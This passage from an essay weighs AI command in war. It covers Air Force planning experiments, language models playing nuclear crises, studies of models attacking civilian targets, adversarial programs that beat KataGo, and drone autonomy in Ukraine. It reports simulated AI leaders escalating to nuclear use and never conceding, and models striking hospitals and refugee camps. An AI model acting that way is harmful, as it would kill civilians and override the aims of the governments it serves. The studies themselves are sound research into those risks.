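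Keeping a person for that one decision may add little delay at long range. If a drone takes a minute to get into position, its missile flies for another minute, and a pilot needs five seconds to approve the shot, removing the pilot shortens the cycle by about 4%. Those five seconds could still decide a duel in which both sides are ready to fire at nearly the same moment. If jamming cut the link to the pilot, the approval might never arrive.

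### Fuel, weather and patience

Most of a war moves more slowly than a dogfight. In late August 1944, George Patton's army ran short of fuel in eastern France and had to stop, though Patton knew where he wanted to go next. In March 2003, a sandstorm slowed the American advance that had outpaced Iraqi commanders. AI could plan fuel deliveries better, and it may speed up planning in general, but trucks would still need time to deliver the fuel.

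Politics can be even slower. The neighbor in the bridge example may need weeks to decide whether to negotiate, and bombing a second bridge the same night won't necessarily make its cabinet decide faster. Scharre thinks people will probably have to suffer and die before governments agree to stop a war, however fast machines fight it. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought in Iraq for more than eight years.

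Sometimes the slower side is delaying on purpose to wear the enemy down. Russia's army retreated from Napoleon in 1812, and distance, hunger and cold did much of the damage to his army. Shooting quickly can also waste missiles. Suppose an enemy sets out four decoys for every real missile launcher. A force that fires at whatever it sees first will waste four out of five missiles on decoys, and deciding faster will only empty its stocks sooner. If a one-minute check could weed out three of the four decoys, half the missiles would go to real launchers, making each missile 2.5 times as useful. But software may be able to do that check in a second, so this is a better argument against careless AI than against fast AI.

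Supporters of the premise can accept most of this and still argue that the opening hours may decide the war. On the morning of June 5, 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in about three hours, and Israel won the war in six days. If AI could find and hit an opponent's airfields, radars and headquarters that thoroughly, the slower side might lose before its patience or its factories could help.

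It is a serious reply, but the 1967 war only partly supports it. Israeli officers had worked on the plan for years, so they had very little left to decide that morning. Much of the speed came from ground crews, who could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes. A devastating first day also does not always decide a war. Germany destroyed well over a thousand Soviet aircraft on June 22, 1941, but still lost the war. The Soviet Union had room to retreat and could move its factories east, which Egypt could not do in six days.

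After Israel's 1967 air strike, Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft, and Israel could not repeat the strike when war came again in 1973. Shelters, spare runways and hidden launchers give human commanders more time, and they may be cheaper than matching an enemy's speed. They would help less in a small country with two airfields and a hostile neighbor whose missiles can arrive in three minutes.

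## Whether AI plans better than officers

The case against human command also depends on AI planning at least as well as officers do, because speed is of little use to a force with bad plans. There is now some direct evidence on tactics, most of it from the US Air Force. The evidence on campaigns and strategy is thinner and harder to interpret, and it comes largely from games.

### The Air Force experiments

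Since April 2025 the Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a team of military programmers write tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each DASH covers one small part of that job.

In the first, the tools worked out the possible responses to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reported that decisions took a seventh of the time and that the software made errors about as often as people did. The crews worked without the tools first and then on similar problems with them, so practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

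The DASH-2 test in the summer of 2025 was about matching weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the program, said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day, an error that a reviewer could miss without checking the forecast.

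The U.S. Department of War's official release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) said the software's accuracy was on par with people's. People also write plans that would fail, so the software can match their accuracy and still produce some bad plans. According to DefenseScoop, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

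The 400-fold figure is based on plans that nobody has checked. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. If the officer checks only the three that the software ranks highest, the whole process would take about six minutes, 2.6 times as fast as the staff. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. No staff could read that many, so the quality of the ranking probably matters more than the number of plans.

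DASH-3, in September 2025, produced the best result for AI so far. AI tools and crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to write courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The crews took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

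Ohlund listed caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had chosen problems outside the crews' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer data, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The company that made the best tool, meanwhile, had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so its software could process them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

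The comparison is also between the best of several tools, at 97%, and people in general, at 48%. The best human crew presumably did better than 48%. Organizers added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it. One lieutenant who came to like the tools still called some of their output "about 80% solutions".

But staffs in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems, with too much to read and too little time. If people plan badly in those conditions and software doesn't, the software has a real advantage.

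The Air Force counts 13 steps in making an executable plan, and writing courses of action is only one of them. If software got each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruined the plan, 67% of plans would be right. Later steps might catch some of the mistakes, or they might build on them.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three steps in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still going on and gave no figures on the quality of the plans.

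The most recent DASH took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules on the use of force changed in the middle of the scenario. Ohlund said the program was moving on to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", in which people have to weigh trade-offs. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or viability, perhaps because such problems are harder to score. Any grader would call using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day a mistake, but two good colonels can disagree about whether to risk a tanker aircraft to save a ship.

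Better results may exist that have not been made public. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note that public evaluations of systems that automate planning from start to finish remain limited because of security and commercial restrictions.

### Two games at the Army War College

AI can also make a staff's planning worse. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that both used Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI.

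In one game, a team of staff officers planning for the Pacific asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked reasonable, and the team built on it. Half an hour later, the players realized that it ignored limits on their resources. One player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

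In the other exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission afterward. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations because it only extends patterns in its training data.

The Taiwan case only weakly supports that conclusion, because people have written a great deal about China, cyberattacks and Taiwan, so the connection has precedent. More likely, the model missed it because it stayed close to a scenario that didn't mention the island, and the students missed it too.

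Donovan was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which is now far behind the best models. Better software can fix errors like leaving out a resource limit, and only two months later the DASH-3 tools accounted for fuel and time. The team's reluctance to drop a bad plan may last longer, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Running both exercises again with a 2026 model would be cheap and would show which problems remain.

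### Language models in simulated crises

Strategy also involves judging how another government will react, and researchers have begun to test language models on this. In the most detailed study so far, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

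Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. This ranking could easily be luck, since a player with an even chance in every game would win at least eight of 12 about 19% of the time. The effect of deadlines looks less likely to be luck. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a time limit and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all six would land in the eight games with a time limit about 3% of the time. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne accepts that the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

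GPT-5.2 also became far more violent under a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Claude crossed it in 86% of games overall and Gemini in 79%. A model's action led to all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

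Claude won most often and crossed the nuclear threshold most often, so a win in this game is not necessarily a result a government would want. A strategist that never concedes would also be a poor fit for the government in the bridge example, whose only aim is a settlement.

The models were fairly good at predicting each other until an opponent changed its behavior. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Human leaders have made the same kind of mistake. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes escalation and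 large differences between models as frequent findings in this field.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied which targets models choose by running 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, with up to three actions per country per turn. All three models carried out attacks that the law of war forbids, on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini did so in about 17% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in about 67%. Drinkall's estimate of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from about 17 in the early turns to 28 in the late ones.

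Half of the available actions were attacks, which Drinkall says may have encouraged violence. He also did not compare the models with humans. LLaMA averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation out of as many as 252 choices, or about one in 70. That is a small share, but an army would not keep a planner who proposed bombing a hospital or a refugee camp that often.

All of these models are out of date. Their successors are more capable, which could make them more restrained or just better at achieving their goals, so the tests need repeating.

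### What AI learns from playing itself

AI's best record as a strategist is in board games. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from games between people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from playing itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations and usually found a better move than its first guess. After the game, it adjusted its first guesses toward the moves found by searching, and its estimates of who was winning toward the actual result. Better guesses then made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

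Self-play works in Go because the program has the exact rules, can easily play millions of games, and receives a correct result at the end of each one. Go also has just two players with opposite interests. In such a game, no opponent can exploit a perfect strategy, so a program can search for one without playing against humans.

Self-play becomes less reliable with more players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers form and break alliances. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes a program trained by self-play on versions without negotiation. It became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its play didn't fit with that of programs that had learned from human games. The paper concludes that self-play alone might not be enough. A government choosing allies has the same problem, because it needs to know how other governments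 behave, and a program can't learn that by playing against copies of itself.

A military can build a simulator and let its AI practice there. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which language models write operational plans and a simulated enemy tries to defeat them. The simulation has rules for movement, weapon range, chance hits and damage. But the AI may learn to beat the simulator rather than a real enemy. Wilcox and Metcalf make this objection to self-play in war, arguing that an AI will learn the wrong lessons from bad starting data.

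Even professional wargames leave out much of what makes war difficult. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood hopes that AI characters that behave like commanders and operators will help, and they might if they make the mistakes that real commanders make.

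### How weak players beat a superhuman program

A program can be superhuman and still have weaknesses that a much worse player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily.

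The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but nothing in that self-play would have led it to try such a strange tactic.

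KataGo's developers have since added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defenses: training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. New attacking programs beat all three. Go is a much simpler contest than war, so a military should probably expect its AI strategist to have blind spots too.

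An enemy would find a military AI's blind spots harder to locate. The Go attackers could practice without limit against an exact copy of KataGo, but a military would guard its AI closely. The enemy would need to steal the model or guess correctly that it resembles one on public sale. People have blind spots too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais, and the Germans kept forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. But a deception that works on one general may fail on the next, whereas if every headquarters runs the same model, a trick that works once may work everywhere until someone changes the model.

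### Prediction and judgment

Economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that better AI will make people more important in war. Their paper, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), treats AI as a tool for prediction, which means using data to fill in missing information. Decisions also require good data and judgment, by which they mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When the price of one input falls, people use more of it, and the inputs they use with it become more valuable. If AI lowers the cost of prediction, data and judgment should therefore become more valuable.

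The threshold at which a Patriot crew should fire depends on judgment in this sense, and the same arithmetic applies to an airstrike. Suppose software puts the probability that a building is an enemy headquarters at $p$. A correct strike is worth $V$, and a mistaken one costs $C$. Striking makes sense if $pV > (1-p)C$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{V+C}.$$

If a mistake is as bad as a correct strike is good, the general should strike when $p$ is above 50%. If a mistake is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. More data about buildings will improve $p$, but the general can't use it to determine whether the right ratio is one or nine. And if the software can assess 1,000 buildings a day where the staff could assess ten, that ratio applies to a hundred times as many decisions.

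Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics, but badly at command and strategy, where information is poor and people disagree about what they want. Enemies will also try to corrupt the data.

They wrote before ChatGPT came out, and the later evidence is mixed. DASH-3 supports the point about data, since the best tool depended on a company carefully preparing the briefing. But people had the same briefing and did worse with it, so poor data may favor officers less than the argument implies. Payne's games fit the account of prediction better, since his models predicted well while their opponents followed a pattern and badly when the pattern broke.

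Language models make it harder to keep judgment separate. They learn from human writing, which is full of judgments, and will rate the worth of an outcome when asked. Payne's models weighed territory against reputation and the risk of nuclear war without being given a formula. But these judgments weren't stable. GPT-5.2 treated nuclear weapons very differently when a deadline was approaching. The judgments also depend on which company made the model. LLaMA attacked nearly four times as many civilian targets as Gemini, so a ministry that chooses between models is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how much civilian harm to accept. Drinkall makes much the same point.

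Whether AI plans better than officers depends largely on which kind of judgment it would replace. A good staff officer applies the general's priorities to cases the general never discussed, and a model could become better at this than most officers. Ohlund said the DASH-2 tools could already rank their recommendations by the commander's intent. But setting the priorities requires value judgments, such as whether a province is worth 10,000 lives, and even a model that predicted the deaths perfectly could not make those judgments more accurately than a cabinet.

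So the economic argument is more convincing for governments than for headquarters staffs. It also contradicts Lacey less than it first seems to, since he too wants officers with a deeper understanding of war. He disagrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly about whether people can still use their judgment once the fighting begins. If they can't, anything they forgot to tell the AI beforehand becomes a danger.

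### Proof of skill when wars are few

It is hard to show that anyone, human or machine, is good at strategy. Suppose an AI strategist would win 60% of evenly matched wars. To distinguish that from a coin toss by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage), a state would need to observe about 150 such wars. Real wars are not evenly matched, which makes a strategist's record even harder to interpret.

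Many officers reach the top without having commanded in a major war, and governments trust them based on exercises, smaller operations and their colleagues' opinions. It would be unfair to require proof of an AI's ability that no general can offer. But governments have centuries of experience with the failures of generals and very little with those of AI strategists.

Past wars are a poor test of a language model's planning, because its training data probably includes how they ended. A better test would be for an AI and a group of officers to follow a war between other countries and each predict events such as how long a bridge will stay closed, where the next attack will come or whether a government will accept a ceasefire. Many of these predictions could be checked within weeks. Prediction is only part of strategy, but a strategist who predicts badly is unlikely to plan well.

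Whether AI appears to plan better than officers also depends on how plans are scored. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that most evaluations of military language models rely on tactical success, and that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can repeat old mistakes about attrition. A plan that destroys every bridge in the province would score well even if the neighbor's government never agreed to negotiate.

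Exercises are still the most practical test, since a military can repeat them. It could put an AI-led side against a human-led side with equal forces, swap the forces, and have a separate team look for tricks like the one that beat KataGo. A small advantage for the AI would take a hundred or more games to detect. A huge one would show up within a few games, because a side with an even chance wins five in a row only about 3% of the time. Lacey's prediction that human command will be ruinous requires a huge advantage, so for tactics and operations a few dozen fairly run exercises could do a lot to confirm or refute it. They would be much weaker evidence about whether an enemy cabinet will give in, because the people playing the cabinet know that nobody will die.

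## Why automated weapons strain human command

A state might need AI in command even if AI never plans better than a good colonel, because a colonel can direct only so many weapons at once. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this so far. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts Ukrainian production at 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, with 7 million planned for 2026. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine's Drone War* cites estimates that drones caused 70 to 80% of both armies' casualties in 2025. People still fly or supervise most of these drones, but software is taking over more of the work.

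### From one pilot to a supervised group

The pilot of a typical small attack drone watches its camera feed through goggles. The pilot flies the drone to the front, searches a road, spots a truck, decides to attack and steers the drone into it.

Software often takes over the final approach to a target before any other part of the steering. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the drone steers itself toward it for the last several hundred meters. Ukrainian drones now use machine vision for this stretch, according to Litnarovych. Hitting a moving truck no longer takes a skilled pilot, but a person still finds and chooses the truck. The news site Trench Art reports that short-range drones began to get this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range winged drones in 2026.

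Software can also spot targets by drawing a box around anything that looks like a vehicle. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average recognition range in combat at one kilometer, up from 300 meters. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, a reporter for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, that the AI can box a target a kilometer away when the pilot can't see it. The pilot still approves the attack, but may have to base that decision on little more than the box.

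A drone that can find its own way without GPS doesn't need a pilot to fly it to the front. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for a whole group of drones and keeps them from colliding. The operator switches between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of getting the system. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that another unit has one operator running five bombers because Ukraine is short of people. This works best when the drones arrive one after another, because if all five need steering at once, four have to wait.

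The drone may then choose the target itself. A person sets the area, time and kind of target, and the drone attacks whatever fits. Kasapoglu describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that appears to select targets this way. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones in the three months to September 2026, and the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Crews may still approve most of its attacks, however.

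In a fully coordinated group, the drones also share what they see and divide the targets among themselves, so two drones don't dive at the same truck. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its target. The supervisor no longer decides which drone goes where. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that Ukrainian units usually sent three to eight drones together against one objective. According to the paper, both sides are racing to develop software that would direct drones, ground robots and artillery together within seconds.

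Armies do not have to take these steps in this order. For example, a cargo group can plan its routes together while a person still handles each delivery.

There seems to be no reliable public count of drones with onboard guidance. The Hornets come to about 110 a day, roughly a ninth of the 1,000 medium- and long-range drones that Ukraine was launching daily in April, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2026). Simpler guidance for the last few hundred meters is probably much more common. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that software may be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

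### Jamming and the fiber-optic cable

The best-known figures on drone guidance come from CSIS. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 hits would take about 670 drones without the software and 130 with it. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold gain, which is cautious because the ranges allow for a gain of 3.5 to eight times. Better crews or easier targets may also explain some of the gain.

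Missions still depend on pilots. LSE IDEAS (2026), a think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. Developers told The Gaze that bad weather and poor visibility can also disrupt the software.

Much of the gain from automation comes from defeating jamming. Scharre (2024) pointed out in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that a remotely piloted drone is useless without its radio link, so both armies jam the link with radio noise. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank during 2023 from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. A single vehicle can now carry its own jammer, so pilots often lose the video feed just when they need it most.

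Jamming can shift the choice of target from the pilot to the drone, even when the pilot would choose better. If jamming cuts the link between them five kilometers from a truck that nobody has seen yet, the drone must either choose a target itself or give up the attack. Losing the link changes little once the pilot has marked the truck, because a person has already chosen the target.

A fiber-optic cable solves the same problem without moving any decision from the operator to the drone. The drone unwinds the cable behind it, and video and commands travel through the glass, where radio noise can't reach them. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Kostiuk and colleagues give a usual range of 10 to 25 kilometers for Russian models, with some reports of 65. According to StrategyPage's *Winning*, 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's use fiber-optic cables, though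 these figures are hard to check.

Fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot in control, but each drone still needs its own pilot, and the cable can't span the 200 kilometers a Hornet flies. At sea, Ukraine has used satellite links instead, and remote control can work very well when the link holds. According to Kasapoglu, operators on shore steered explosive boats throughout their missions, and Ukraine has destroyed or damaged roughly 30% of the naval forces centered on Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

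### How many pilots does a drone war need?

In October 2025, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's armed forces said that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day, according to DroneXL (2025). Suppose each flight takes half an hour, and one person can look after $n$ drones at a time. The number of eight-hour shifts needed each day is

$$S = \frac{9{,}000 \times 0.5}{8n}.$$

| Drones per person | Shifts per day | Attention available per flight |
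|---|---|---|
| 1 | 563 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 113 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 28 | 90 seconds |
| 100 | 6 | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.8 seconds |

Having each person control 20 drones instead of one saves about 535 shifts a day, which is useful, but Ukraine can clearly manage without it. Kasapoglu puts Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at about 20,000 soldiers, and ordinary brigades also have drone units. Even when software flies the drones, people still have to charge the batteries and attach the bombs. With crews of three to six, the same flights would take about 1,700 to 3,400 shifts, and many of those people would still have work to do.

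Launching many drones at once is harder to staff than spreading the same number of flights over a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 9,000 half-hour flights put only about 190 drones in the air at any moment. If an army launched all 9,000 in the same half hour, it would need 9,000 pilots, or 450 supervisors if each oversaw 20 drones. Few armies could gather 9,000 trained pilots for one attack, so an army attacking on that scale has to automate the flying.

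It may also have to stop approving targets one by one. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each target can handle at most 60 drones in half an hour, and only if the targets appear at even intervals. Real targets tend to come in bunches, because trucks travel in convoys.

### The soldiers who remain

Most of the people at the front are not pilots. Kasapoglu describes Ukrainian positions about 50 meters apart with two or three soldiers in each, or 64 to 96 soldiers per mile. Holding the whole 1,100-kilometer front that way would take roughly 44,000 to 66,000 people in the forward line alone. Armies of Napoleon's time put about 20,000 men on each mile, and Germany had about 3,500 per mile on the Western Front in 1915, so troop density began falling long before AI.

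Ground robots are starting to take over some of soldiers' work, mainly carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Zelenskyy has promised the army 50,000 ground robots in 2026. In April, Ukrainian units reportedly captured a Russian position using only drones and robots.

But Kostiuk and colleagues still called the robots experimental in February. Units typically had two or three for every 30 soldiers. Most needed an operator within line of sight, and they could get stuck in debris or lose their connection under trees. Soldiers also had to keep repairing them. An AI that took command of this war would give orders to tens of thousands of people as well as to machines, and it would have to account for what frightened, tired soldiers can do.

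### Do automated weapons need an automated commander?

One argument for letting software assign targets is that a person can't do it fast enough. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match 20 drones with 20 targets, one drone to each, and software can find a good match in a fraction of a second. Losses make the problem harder because each lost drone's target has to be reassigned. If a group loses a drone every five seconds and its supervisor needs ten seconds to reassign each target, then after a minute the group will have lost 12 drones and the supervisor will have reassigned only six targets. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor can't reassign any.

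All of this happens inside one group of drones, over seconds or minutes, which shows that software should match drones to targets, but a person can still decide why the group is there. An analysis in The Jerusalem Post describes such a division of labor, in which the commander sets the mission, its boundaries, the rules for using force and the conditions for breaking off, and the machine works within them. Navies have done something similar for more than a century with mines, which explode without anyone choosing the ship, in minefields whose location an admiral chose.

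Broken links are also a problem for an AI commander. If a general at headquarters can't reach a group of drones, an AI at the same headquarters can't either. Jamming is therefore a reason to put more software on the drones whether a human or an AI commands them.

A NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025 showed how much people can do with good software. According to Kasapoglu, about ten Ukrainians using the Delta system notionally destroyed 17 armored vehicles and made 30 more strikes in roughly half a day, against a force of several thousand. But their opponents also had human commanders, so the exercise doesn't show how the Ukrainians would have done against an AI.

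*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, 2026) examines four competitions, including quantity against quality. In an example recounted in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 excellent aircraft that can destroy nine opponents for every loss fight 950 cheaper ones. By Lanchester's square law, the excellent aircraft have a strength of $9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000$ and the cheaper ones $950^2 = 902{,}500$, so the cheaper ones win with about 300 left.

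The force of simpler aircraft may also cost less. The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. The nine-to-one ratio comes from comparing Germany's first jet fighter with an American propeller plane in 1945, and the team thinks this is probably about the largest advantage a side can get against a capable rival. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit, and the square law has fit real battles poorly.

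The example also assumes that all 950 aircraft can fight at once. If some must wait in reserve, then under Atkinson and colleagues' version of the law, the cheap force wins only if it can keep about 650 in action. That would take 650 remote pilots, or 33 supervisors with 20 aircraft each. The RAND team's case for quantity therefore depends heavily on automating the flying, though a human general can still command the 33 supervisors.

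The team also asked whether AI would favor central or dispersed control. It expects mission command to survive, meaning that senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. Even a more intelligent headquarters can't analyze information it hasn't received. The team therefore expects neither a single AI general directing everything nor swarms that set their own course.

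This is a good argument against one all-controlling AI, but it doesn't show that people will stay in command. An army could divide decisions between headquarters and the front in this way and use an AI at both.

The best argument for automated command is that an AI might coordinate groups of weapons faster than people can. Suppose an army has 8,000 drones in groups of 20. It needs 400 supervisors, 20 officers above them and one commander. When a gap opens in the enemy's defenses, the news has to pass up two levels and the orders have to come down two. At five minutes a level, that takes 20 minutes. An AI connected to every group might do it in seconds.

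If the drones fly 30 kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour, the trip still takes 18 minutes, so removing the human chain cuts the total from 38 minutes to 18 and makes the force about twice as fast. If that doubled the effectiveness of every drone, a human-led army would need about 41% more drones to compensate, by the square law. That would be expensive but far from ruinous. A human-led army could also reduce the delay by letting the 20 officers move drones between sectors without asking the commander.

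Relying on people to set the aims also has a weakness, because mission command was designed for human subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all of its principles can apply to machines. A lieutenant ordered to stop trucks from reaching a bridge will probably ask for new orders if the bridge has already fallen. Drones ordered to attack trucks on the road to the bridge until dark may keep attacking, even if the trucks belong to people trying to leave.

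## When human approval stops being control

Officers could keep nearly all of an AI's speed by approving its recommendations within seconds. The argument against human command assumes that review removes much of the gain from AI, which would not be true of reviews this short. But such short reviews may not give the officers any control. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

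### Deference, trust and a test of control

Deference means following an AI's recommendation without independently judging its merits. This is sometimes reasonable. A navigator doesn't redo a calculator's multiplication by hand, because calculators multiply reliably. Trust in a system is justified if it has done the same kind of task well in similar conditions, and if someone would notice when it stopped doing so. A good record of finding tanks in a desert doesn't justify trusting a program to find fighters in a city.

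Even justified trust is different from control. If a program is always right and an officer approves everything it recommends, the strikes will hit the right targets, but they would have done so without the officer.

An officer's approval of a program's recommendation amounts to control only if the officer has time to consider it, some information from another source, the skill to judge it, and the power to refuse it without being overruled or losing their career. The officer must also refuse some recommendations in practice. Falling short on any one of these conditions can make approval meaningless. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire, but its screen showed the jet as a missile.

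Refusals are easy to count, but the refusal rate means little until someone has separately measured the program's error rate. If the program is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that it gets 100 recommendations right in a row is about one in 38,000, so an officer who approves 100 in a row is almost certainly missing errors. If the program is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 37%, so 100 straight approvals are only weak evidence that the officer is missing errors.

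### What overloaded officers do

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect officers to fail this kind of test in a high-intensity war. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* describes an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and ends up hiding them in her hat. The college's website dates the essay September 9, 2026, but it is probably about two years older, since it refers to Kathleen Hicks as the deputy secretary of defense, a post she left in January 2025. If so, the forecast predates the 2026 war with Iran.

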